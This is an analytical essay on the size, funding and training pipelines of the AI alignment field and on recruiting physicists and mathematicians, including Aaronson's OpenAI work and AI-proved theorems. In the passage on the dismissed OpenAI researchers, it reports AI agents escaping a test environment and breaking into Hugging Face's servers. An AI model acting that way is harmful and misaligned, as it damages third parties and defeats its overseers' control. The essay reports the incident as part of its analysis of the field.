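*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), one of the most detailed public estimates of the field's size, lists 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety research, with about 600 full-time equivalents, and another 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. The technical figure covers slightly more than alignment because it includes firms that protect AI systems from attackers. About a fifth of the 600 are in university groups, and 15% work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta.

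These numbers are rough. They are "an intuitive guess" based on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published research. Commenters doubted the figures for AI companies in particular. The list has 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought its safety team had more than 40. Another noticed that the new count had raised the estimates for past years. That reader estimated that if later counts raise the 2025 figure in the same way, the true total is 50% to 100% higher, which would be roughly 900 to 1,200 people. But the list may overcount in one place, because it includes 20 people at MATS, which mainly trains researchers for other organisations.

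The post estimates that the technical workforce grows by 21% a year. That may be too low, because the calculation assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since its first year. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. The same author had estimated 300 technical researchers in 2022, and the estimate doubled in three years. That implies growth of about 26% a year, but part of the increase comes from including organisations that the earlier count left out. A range of 20% to 30% seems reasonable. One commenter thought that capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, was growing by 30% to 40% a year.

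### Two fellowships

MATS pairs beginners with established researchers for about three months. It advertises openly, and 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, a language model screened out about a tenth of them and then scored the rest against written criteria. This left 804 applicants, who chose the mentors they wanted to work with. The mentors ranked 189 of them. MATS offered places to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

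For applicants who wanted to do experimental research, the score was

0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills,

where technical skill was half machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one.

Suppose a mathematician scores 9 out of 10 for research in a distant area, 3 for machine learning, 4 for software, 10 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. The discount for distant research lowers the 9 to 5.4, technical skill comes to 4.7, and the total is 5.4. A student with 6 for research in a directly relevant area, 7 each for machine learning, software and soft skills, and 6 for mathematics would total 6.4. Without the discount, the mathematician would score 7.2 and rank above the student. Favouring relevant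 experience makes sense when fellows have only twelve weeks, but it also builds something like the pivot penalty into admissions.

Mathematicians can avoid this formula by applying for theoretical work. Of the 687 people who listed theory among their interests, 36 (5.2%) got an offer, compared with 6.4% of those who listed experimental research. Many applicants listed both and are counted in both rates.

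Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, runs a longer and much better-paid fellowship. It does not require publications or previous machine learning experience, according to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026). Fellows work with Anthropic's researchers on an experimental project that fits the company's priorities, mostly using models and tools available to outsiders.

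| | MATS, summer 2026 | Anthropic Fellows, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | Four months |
| Stipend | $15,000, plus housing and meals | About $65,000, plus benefits |
| Stipend per week | $1,250 | $3,850 |
| Computing budget | $12,000 | About $60,000 |
| Stipend and computing | $27,000 | About $125,000 |

Neither total includes the mentors' time, which is probably the scarcest resource. MATS needed 100 mentors for 120 fellows in the summer of 2026. Its fellows can also apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* reports that about 80% of recent extension applicants got one.

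MATS reports that it has trained more than 450 researchers and that 80% of those who finished before 2025 now work directly on AI safety or security. Anthropic reports that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers and that over 40% of the first cohort later joined the company full time.

### Grants for people who already have posts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set up the Alignment Project in 2025 to pay researchers from many disciplines to work on alignment. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI judged them on relevance, feasibility, originality, usefulness and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board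 chose 60 projects.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules, incentives and information affect behaviour. Their planned work includes examining what happens if designers choose what an AI system remembers and forgets. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which could make a model's behaviour easier to predict.

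Like Weaver's physicists, these academics can keep their posts and use tools they already have. The institute also offers them an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with throughout the project. This may help with not knowing where to start, a problem that mathematicians at the Sydney institute described.

But applicants had only a 7.5% chance of winning. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, and the average return per applicant, including those who won nothing, was about £34,000. Myers's work on the NIH suggests that scientists weigh this kind of average when they decide whether to change direction. The institute had planned a second round for the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely, though the institute expects to make other academic grants. An economist who spent months preparing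 for the second round would have had nothing to apply for. The first grants date from February 2026, so it is too early to know how many recipients will stay in alignment.

Coefficient Giving relies less on open competitions. It usually finds projects through its own research, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers and funders. Its grants to academics include $412,500 over two years for a team led by a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, and $1.65 million over three years for the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin.

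Coefficient Giving can also act quickly. It approved its first grant to MAISI, Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians, 12 days after the first conversation, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the officer who investigates it. Seeking people out in this way is much closer to Weaver's practice than an open competition is.

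MAISI is the most direct current attempt to recruit senior mathematicians. Hemmadi reports that it aims to develop precise, reusable ways to quantify the risks of AI. It was announced in September, so it can be judged only on its design so far.

### How much of the success is selection?

MATS admits about one applicant in eighteen, so most of its alumni might have found work in the field without it. According to MATS (2026), a reference from an AI safety organisation predicts selection better than any other kind of reference. Many successful applicants therefore already have connections in the field, and MATS cannot take credit for all of the 80% of alumni who work in it.

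MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications from three earlier cohorts with the ratings mentors later gave the fellows. The applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Each comparison covered fewer than 70 fellows and used several predictors at once, which tends to overstate the fit. A coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to how well fellows did, and the analysis recommends giving it less weight or dropping it.

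Selection may still matter a good deal, since only people who got in have ratings, and MATS had already turned away the applicants it thought weakest. A score can be useless for ranking the people who passed and still work well for screening out applicants who would have failed. The ratings are also crude, because mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything.

Average ratings stayed nearly the same over four cohorts, even though MATS changed how it reviewed applications. MATS concluded from its analysis that quality depends more on who applies than on how it chooses among applicants. If so, persuading different people to apply would raise quality more than refining the scores.

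In a 2025 survey answered by 123 alumni, MATS asked how the programme had helped them. Better research or technical skills got 32 mentions, a stronger CV 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. Contacts and credentials together got more than twice as many mentions as skills. This affects how many researchers the programme adds to the field, because a fellow who gets a job through a better CV may take it from another capable applicant. If employers leave posts empty for lack of candidates they trust, however, a credential can add a researcher. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and treats the survey as an upper limit on its impact.

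MATS could run a better test by following, for three years, the people on its summer 2026 waiting list who never got a place, and comparing their careers with those of the fellows. All 63 people on the list had impressed at least one mentor. Mentors ranked the fellows higher, so some difference in ability would remain, but the comparison would be far more informative than the 80% figure.

Anthropic's figure of over 40% has a different problem. The four-month fellowship lets the company see how people work before it hires them, so it is partly a long job interview. It evidently helps Anthropic recruit, but we don't know how many of the fellows it hired would otherwise have joined another safety team or worked on something else entirely.

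### Dependence on one main funder

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving. The table uses estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, many of which are guesses based on public information. It may count some money twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 72% | $1 billion | 56% |
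| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $350 million | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | 0% | $250 million | 14% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 6% |
| Others | About $64 million | 12% | About $80 million | 4% |

Coefficient Giving reports a lower figure for 2025, $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field, but that would still be about 70% of the total. The estimates leave out most government money and what AI companies spend on their own safety research. But a researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down has few other philanthropic funders to ask for a large grant.

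The danger is greatest for organisations with no other income. In 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant process took six weeks, and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution has no other funder for now, but hopes to raise money from a mix of sources once it has shown results.

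Spending has also grown much faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Even the NIH's slower expansion ended with more trained scientists than its later budgets could support. Some of Coefficient Giving's grants run for two or three years, so if its budget stopped growing, newcomers would probably be affected first. MATS has moved to three fellowships a year. If each took 120 people, it would train 360 a year, while 21% growth in a workforce of 600 would create only about 126 new jobs, plus any that people vacate.

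Coefficient Giving argues that waiting would be worse, because it thinks AI could transform society within a few years and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well. It also denies that its goal is to move money, and expects to keep rejecting many good proposals. This is a reasonable case for spending early if its forecast is right. If powerful AI takes much longer to arrive, the field will need funders willing to keep paying for the people it has trained.

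New patrons are reducing Coefficient Giving's share, but many of them also depend on the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Resolution expects more philanthropic money to follow Anthropic's stock-market listing. OpenAI has also given the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's funds, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business support it too. OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wants to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI has said that its money will not affect which projects the institute chooses.

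Nothing in the list of funded projects suggests that OpenAI broke that promise. But a company can influence research without choosing the projects. Researchers who hope for another grant may avoid conclusions that would embarrass a sponsor. They may also decide not to write some proposals, and nobody else would know.

### The pull of AI companies

AI companies can offer pay, computing power and early access to their models, and nonprofits struggle to match all three. Resolution pays well above the usual university and nonprofit rates, but says it will not match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. Anthropic pays its fellows about three times MATS's weekly stipend. The companies also take part in programmes run by others. For example, MATS's mentors include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

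It is hard to find out how many trainees end up at the companies. MATS's alumni survey reports that 94% of respondents from one recent cohort were at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies. Those categories overlap, and the analysis elsewhere gives lower figures for safety organisations, so the survey does not give a reliable answer.

Money isn't the only reason researchers join AI companies. In July 2026 Tsimerman announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. In his view, the best place to do such work is inside a company that builds the models (Nichols 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). Less than six weeks later, he also announced MAISI, an institute outside the companies. The argument for working inside a company is strong when the research needs unreleased models or is meant to change how the company trains its next one, but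 it is much weaker for a mathematician who needs colleagues and time to think.

Researchers at a company must also follow its rules about what they can tell outsiders. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

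OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said its work required a high degree of trust. It said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say exactly what they had done.

Three researchers dismissed by OpenAI accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter,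 he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company can have legitimate secrets and a safety researcher can mishandle them. Even so, METR's work depended on information from people inside OpenAI, and staff who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs may now be slower to answer an evaluator's questions. University and nonprofit researchers can also be fired, but seldom by the company whose systems they are investigating.

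Funders outside the AI companies are trying to draw people away from them. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to ask for higher salaries and more computing power. It has also launched Project Tailwind, which looks for people to start new safety organisations, because it believes many staff at AI companies could achieve more on their own.

### Crowding into a few topics

The organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* are concentrated in a few kinds of research. Adding up the list's entries gives these totals:

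| Main topic of the organisation | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed or general technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations: testing what models can and will do | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Theory, including provably safe AI | 13 | 2% |
| Everything else | 97 | 16% |

Each organisation gets only one label, so the shares are approximate. All 40 of Anthropic's people, for example, count under interpretability, although the company does many other kinds of safety research. The mixed groups probably include some theorists, but even five times as many theorists as counted here would make up only about a tenth of the field.

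Training programmes help to keep this pattern in place by steering fellows towards experiments, even if they don't discourage theory. MATS's fellows choose among existing mentors, so a topic that nobody senior works on gets no trainees. Anthropic wants its fellows to produce a public result, such as a paper, within about four months, and an experiment on an existing model is far more likely to lead to one than work on a new theory.

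Whether this is agenda distortion depends on which problems matter most, which we can't tell from the headcount. Someone who expects dangerous systems to resemble today's language models has good reason to want most researchers studying those models. But someone who thinks tests will fail on systems much more capable than their testers will be alarmed that there are only 13 theorists.

Some funders have decided that the balance is wrong. The Alignment Project funded mathematics, economics and cognitive science alongside machine learning because it believes alignment needs many disciplines. Resolution is hiring theorists as well as experimenters, and plans to use AI to do part of the theoretical work. Many people seem to be interested in theory. In a single round, 687 people told MATS that they would like to work on it, about fifty times the number of theory jobs on the 2025 list.

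## Whether to recruit physicists and mathematicians into alignment

Researchers disagree about whether alignment needs more theorists. Some think the field mostly works on easy problems and needs people who, like physicists, are trained to attack hard ones. Others reply that brilliant outsiders have already tried, and that they applied their old tools to whatever problems fit those tools. The argument has become more complicated now that AI is extremely good at mathematics.

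### Wentworth's case for physicists

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) makes the best-known argument for recruiting physicists. He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks most researchers work on problems that yield results, whether or not those problems must be solved to avert disaster for humanity. He takes this as given and tries to explain how it happened.

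Part of the explanation is selection. Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each with a few months' funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, realises she is making no progress and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right. He produces some small results and gets more money. Anyone can see that Bob has produced something, but it is very hard to measure whether he has made AI any safer.

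Renewing funding only for early results could quickly shift a field toward easy problems. Suppose 100 newcomers start, half on hard problems and half on easy ones, and a funder renews only those who have a result after six months. If one in ten people on hard problems has a result, and eight in ten on easy problems, then 5 people remain on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. The share working on hard problems has fallen from 50% to 11%, even though no one changed their mind about what to work on.

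Wentworth also thinks that when newcomers see no way to begin on the hard part of a problem, they go back to something easier and make excuses for it. He believes physicists do this less because they tend to see ways to start that others miss. He wants recruits with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself, and he has found no short course that replaces years of technical study. He blames the problem on the field's reliance on university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, because they attract fairly typical science undergraduates. He would recruit physicists instead and encourage them to form a mostly separate community.

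The selection argument is plausible, but it does not by itself justify recruiting physicists, because they would depend on the same impatient funders. If they were three times as likely as other newcomers to get a visible result on a hard problem, 15 would survive the first renewal in the example above, and still only 27% of the field would be working on hard problems. Giving everyone longer before the first review might do as much good.

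Wentworth's evidence about physicists is also thin. It comes largely from people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, and physicists who attend it already like its problems. One of ILIAD's organisers was flattered by the praise but thought it silly to dismiss the rest of the field. A reviewer later wrote under the post that Wentworth gets checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS's fellows, and that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems people can solve.

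Another objection is that alignment may not need much theory. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often with crude tricks, and predicts that alignment will progress the same way. Wentworth does not want only theorists, and this objection is stronger against recruiting mathematicians than against recruiting physicists who run experiments. The usual reply is that a method nobody understands may stop working on systems much more capable than those it was tested on.

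### Colbourn's fellowship for the world's best

Wentworth would be content with postdocs. Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, suggests paying people such as the mathematician Terence Tao perhaps $5 million each to work on alignment for a year. Leading alignment researchers would name the people they most wanted. Those chosen would first attend a two-week retreat, with a week of reading and a week of discussion, and any who became seriously interested would get the fellowship. Unlike a prize, the fellowship would pay them whether or not they solved anything.

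Colbourn reasons that the stakes are enormous, that other programmes already look for promising beginners, and that famous recruits would bring the subject prestige. Colbourn answers the objection that such people do not care about money by saying that few of them have considered what they could do with a very large sum, such as founding their own institute.

Five million dollars would pay for about 40 of Anthropic's four-month fellowships, including computing. A few scientists achieve far more than the rest, so a single recruit could be worth that much, but only if their ability carries over to alignment. Colbourn's own example is not encouraging, since the four Fields medallists hired by the Chinese technology company Huawei all continued with research very close to their earlier work.

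Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, objected that such a programme would choose the wrong people. He argued that scientists become famous in subjects where it is quickly obvious who is right, and may do much worse without that feedback. He also argued that they would not know what the real difficulties were, and that the funders could not tell good work from bad. Colbourn answered that somebody should at least try it, which is reasonable, since a two-week retreat would cost little and could show whether anyone was interested.

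Colbourn approached several funders, but none ran even a pilot, probably in part because of general caution about the risks. By the time the proposal appeared in March 2023, Colbourn thought it came too late to be the best option and cared more about a worldwide halt to developing human-level AI. MAISI plans to host mathematics professors for a semester, which is a milder version of the same idea and may provide the test Colbourn wanted.

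### Students at a symposium in France

One critic told Wentworth that people had already more or less tested his idea and it did not work. About two years earlier, the critic had organised a symposium on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it, for International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students from the École normale supérieure, an elite French university. In the long run, success in alignment came from people who were already motivated, had read about the subject and were willing to publish their work online, not from these prodigies.

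The critic gave no figures, and the symposium did not test what Wentworth proposed. Wentworth told another commenter that raw intelligence was necessary, but that he had physics postdocs in mind mostly because they had learned a lot of applied mathematics. Olympiad medallists have the intelligence but have not yet had time to learn as much mathematics. Another person involved in the French recruiting added that the recruiters had not tried to attract doctoral students. The result is still a reason for caution about choosing recruits by test scores alone.

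### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

The same critic's other example was Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who had spent most of his career on the theory of quantum computers. In June 2022, Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he would spend a year at the company working on the foundations of AI safety. Readers of his blog had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He had answered that he would need a technical question that he had an unusual angle on and might be able to answer, and that money was not the main issue. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask Aaronson whether he was serious.

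The move carried little risk for Aaronson because he worked mostly from Texas, kept 30% of his time for his quantum computing group and could return to his professorship. He ended up staying two years instead of one.

OpenAI's team hoped that he could apply interactive proofs, a branch of his own subject that studies how a weak checker can test the claims of a powerful but untrustworthy prover. For example, a colour-blind person can test a friend's claim that two balls are different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. A friend who was lying about the colours can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be almost certain that the colours differ, even without being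 able to see the difference.

The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that questioning of this kind can check the answer to any precisely stated problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take far too long. The hope was that a person could use something similar to force a much cleverer AI to tell the truth. But the theorem applies only to claims that have been stated mathematically. Aaronson, in his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, wondered how anyone could state mathematically that an AI will be nice, and suggested that this was "like, 90% of the problem".

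His best-known result at OpenAI was about something else, a way to watermark the text that a language model writes. A model gives each possible next word a probability pᵢ and then picks one at random. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the preceding words generate a random-looking number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the program picks the word with the largest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

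Each word still appears with its usual probability, so the text is no worse. But anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and see that the chosen words have unusually high ones. Suppose there are always two equally likely next words. The program picks the one with the larger number, which averages 2/3, compared with 1/2 for text that somebody else wrote. Over 200 words, that gap is about eight times the typical chance variation in the average.

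OpenAI never used the scheme, partly because it feared customers would leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind has put a very similar one into its Gemini models. A student can easily defeat either one by asking for an essay in French and then running it through a translation program.

Wentworth's critic saw all this as a clear case of searching under the streetlight, because Aaronson applied familiar techniques to a problem that suited them. The criticism is largely fair, since the watermark relies on a standard cryptographic tool and detecting students' essays is very different from controlling a dangerous AI.

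Aaronson had already defended the approach in a podcast interview with Filan (2023). He argued that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experimental data, so that researchers can use something outside their own heads to find out when an idea is wrong. For decades alignment had neither, and he thought researchers should work on small pieces of the problem that had at least one. This is a good rule for making progress on individual pieces, but following it doesn't establish that they add up to a solution. To argue that they would, Aaronson relied on his expectation that AI systems would learn to deceive people gradually and clumsily, so that researchers could practise on the early attempts.

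After about three years of this work, Aaronson said that almost all the field's progress had been experimental and that he still had no "systematic answer" to what theorists could do. He did have a collection of separate problems where theory had helped or might help.

One of them came from Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. It concerns a neural network that turns 40 yes-or-no inputs into 20 numbers. If the network's internal settings are random, each number has roughly an even chance of being negative, so a given combination of inputs makes all 20 negative with a probability of about 1/2²⁰. There are 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, so about 2²⁰ of them, or a million, should make all 20 numbers negative. It would be extremely unlikely by chance for none to do so. Christiano conjectured that when none do, there is nearly always a short, checkable reason. If he is right,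 researchers have better grounds to hope that they can prove a network will never do a particular bad thing.

Aaronson doubts the conjecture but likes that it has an answer. He and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, worked out which random networks are suitable for studying it. Some are unsuitable because they give almost the same output whatever the input. They proved that very wide networks avoid this only if the function each unit applies to its input averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common choice, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't meet this condition, but it does if you subtract its average. Dunbar and Aaronson have not settled the conjecture.

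This looks more like a success for recruitment than the watermark does. Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's who had left quantum computing for alignment years earlier, knew what the field needed and posed the question, and Aaronson and Dunbar made it precise. Luria and Delbrück divided their work in much the same way in 1943. This division of work also suggests a problem with Wentworth's separate community of physicists, who would have fewer people to pose such questions.

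Aaronson has also stayed in the field. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had recruited him, both resigned from OpenAI, and in May 2024 the company split up their team, which included him. He wrote at the time, in *Openness on OpenAI*, that he would keep looking for problems in AI safety but expected to remain mainly an academic, and that he never wanted to have to censor himself about his work. He has since used money from Coefficient Giving to build a group in Austin that recruits doctoral students and postdocs. Although OpenAI discarded his main invention, recruiting him brought the field a senior theorist who now trains others.

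### Interesting problems and respectable ones

Wentworth and Colbourn both want people to work on alignment because it is important. Aaronson wrote in 2022 that he had "an absolutely terrible track record" of choosing topics for their importance and had spent his career following one puzzle after another. He also admitted that he had avoided AI risk until recent advances, such as the language model GPT-3, let him justify the subject to critics. Two years later he thought that avoiding it for 15 years had been a huge mistake.

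An academic at the University of Melbourne, some of whose mathematics students had moved into alignment, similarly predicted that colleagues in machine learning would take up the subject if it was interesting in itself or likely to bring them status. The academic expected that they would tend to choose topics also useful for capabilities research.

The usual counterexample is the physicists of the Second World War, including Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who pressed the American government to take the atomic bomb seriously because they understood what was at stake. But the bomb was a problem in nuclear physics, so they could work on it with the expertise they already had, whereas a number theorist who is just as worried about AI has to start again in a new field.

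If Aaronson is typical, a patron would do better to pay experienced alignment researchers to write down good problems, and to invite particular people to work on them, than to offer larger salaries. Someone replying to Colbourn's proposal added that AI safety was more of a social scene in the San Francisco Bay Area than a research community, and that many capable scientists would not fit in. They recommended producing papers to normal academic standards. That would be a cheap way to make the subject look more respectable, but it would hardly answer Wentworth's complaint if the papers were dull and addressed minor problems.

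### Recruits who end up building AI

At worst, a physicist whom Weaver recruited into biology could go back to physics. But someone who learns enough about neural networks to study their safety can also get a job making them more powerful, often for more money. Colbourn called this a significant risk and thought it might be reason enough to reject the fellowship, because brilliant people who had acquired a taste for wealth could convince themselves that AI was not very dangerous. He suggested first asking candidates for a rough research plan, to check that they were aiming at the right problem.

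It is often hard to say who has defected from safety work. According to Aaronson, Dario Amodei helped start OpenAI's safety group. Amodei now runs Anthropic, which employs many safety researchers and also builds some of the world's most powerful models. Some research also serves both safety and product development. For example, training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it better behaved and a better product.

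The number of recruits a programme can acceptably lose to capabilities research depends on the sizes of the two fields. One commenter, criticising a plan to convert capabilities researchers, suggested that progress in each field might grow with the logarithm of effort, so that one more person in a field of n people would add about 1/n. If alignment has 1,000 researchers and capabilities research has 50,000, a recruit who stays adds about 1/1,000 to alignment and one who defects adds about 1/50,000 to capabilities. Under these assumptions, a programme could lose most of its recruits and still do more good than harm.

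But someone else in the discussion estimated that fewer than 1,000 people were responsible for most progress towards general AI. A recruit who defected and joined them would cancel out one who stayed. The calculation also assumes that the same proportional gain is worth as much in either field, and nobody knows whether it is. Still, it suggests that leakage is a minor worry with ordinary recruits and a serious one with the stars Colbourn had in mind, who are the most likely to end up among the thousand.

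### Less time than earlier fields had

Recruiting scientists has usually taken a long time to produce results. Delbrück went to California in 1937 and published his famous experiment with Luria six years later. Rockefeller grants in molecular biology came, on average, nineteen years before the Nobel Prizes that people now cite in their favour. But Coefficient Giving thinks that AI could transform society within a few years.

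AI may also overtake recruits during their training. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports the length of task that AI models complete half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's time. Public models now manage up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, and METR found that this figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about 2,700 hours, more than a working year, by the end of a two-year fellowship. The trend may not last, and software tasks differ from alignment theory, but a funder who plans to train a beginner for several years needs to consider what work will remain for them.

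### When AI proves the theorems

The case for recruiting mathematicians has changed quickly, but AI has changed mathematics even faster. In February 2026 a contest called First Proof gave AI models ten research-level questions that their training data was unlikely to contain. The models solved more than half within a week, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). By August an internal OpenAI model had solved ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, concluded that this was "pretty clearly the last year" of research in those subjects as people had known it.

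In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

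Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that it runs to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge also supplied the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody had to read all the pages. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has verified it. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

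A patron therefore no longer needs to recruit a mathematician just to prove a theorem that alignment researchers have already stated. An OpenAI model has refuted one of the Alignment Research Center's conjectures. Even the smaller problems that beginners used to train on are disappearing. A reader of Aaronson's blog complained that one of OpenAI's August results would have made a good student project.

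But proving theorems was never the main obstacle in alignment. Aaronson told a reader in 2024 that problems of the form "formalise this idea" were very common, while good problems that were already formalised, with a conjecture to prove or disprove, were much rarer. AI is now very good at solving problems that are already formalised. There is less evidence that it can take a concern, such as whether a model will behave well once it is more powerful than its makers, and express it accurately in mathematics.

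### Scarcer judgement or less need for recruits

One reading of these developments is that human judgement will become more valuable. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

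In August Claude improved a long-standing result about the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic had two mathematicians validate the paper and write a short version that other experts could follow. The same month, Alpöge and Claude settled an old question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere in a paper of nearly 100 pages. A Stanford mathematician told Quanta Magazine that the paper was very poorly written.

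Alignment should need more of this work than mathematics does. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its assumptions, but it cannot check whether those assumptions describe a real AI system. Relying on an AI to judge whether research on controlling AI is sound is also a problem if people are doing that research because they cannot yet trust such systems.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. AI agents were given two questions that human researchers had already studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had studied the questions rejected both results. The sample is tiny, but it fits the view that AI has become good at carrying out research but not yet at recognizing what counts as an answer.

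The other reading is that recruitment will soon matter much less. The study by Kirgis and colleagues dates from July. By November, METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and that they were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. If judgement is the next ability AI acquires, a programme that takes five years to produce people with good judgement will finish too late. Money might then achieve more if spent on computing, or on the few people who can already direct AI systems well, than on another class of fellows.

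Even if judgement becomes scarce, newcomers may not have the kind that is needed. Mathematicians can tell whether a definition is natural and whether an argument has a hidden gap, and both skills are useful in alignment. But deciding which problems matter takes knowledge of AI systems and how they fail, and recruits from other fields start with very little of it. This is one reason for the pivot penalty, which AI tools may not remove. On balance, the evidence favours quickly bringing in a modest number of experienced theorists and pairing each with someone who knows alignment. The case for starting large numbers of beginners on long courses in mathematical theory is much weaker than it would have been five years ago.

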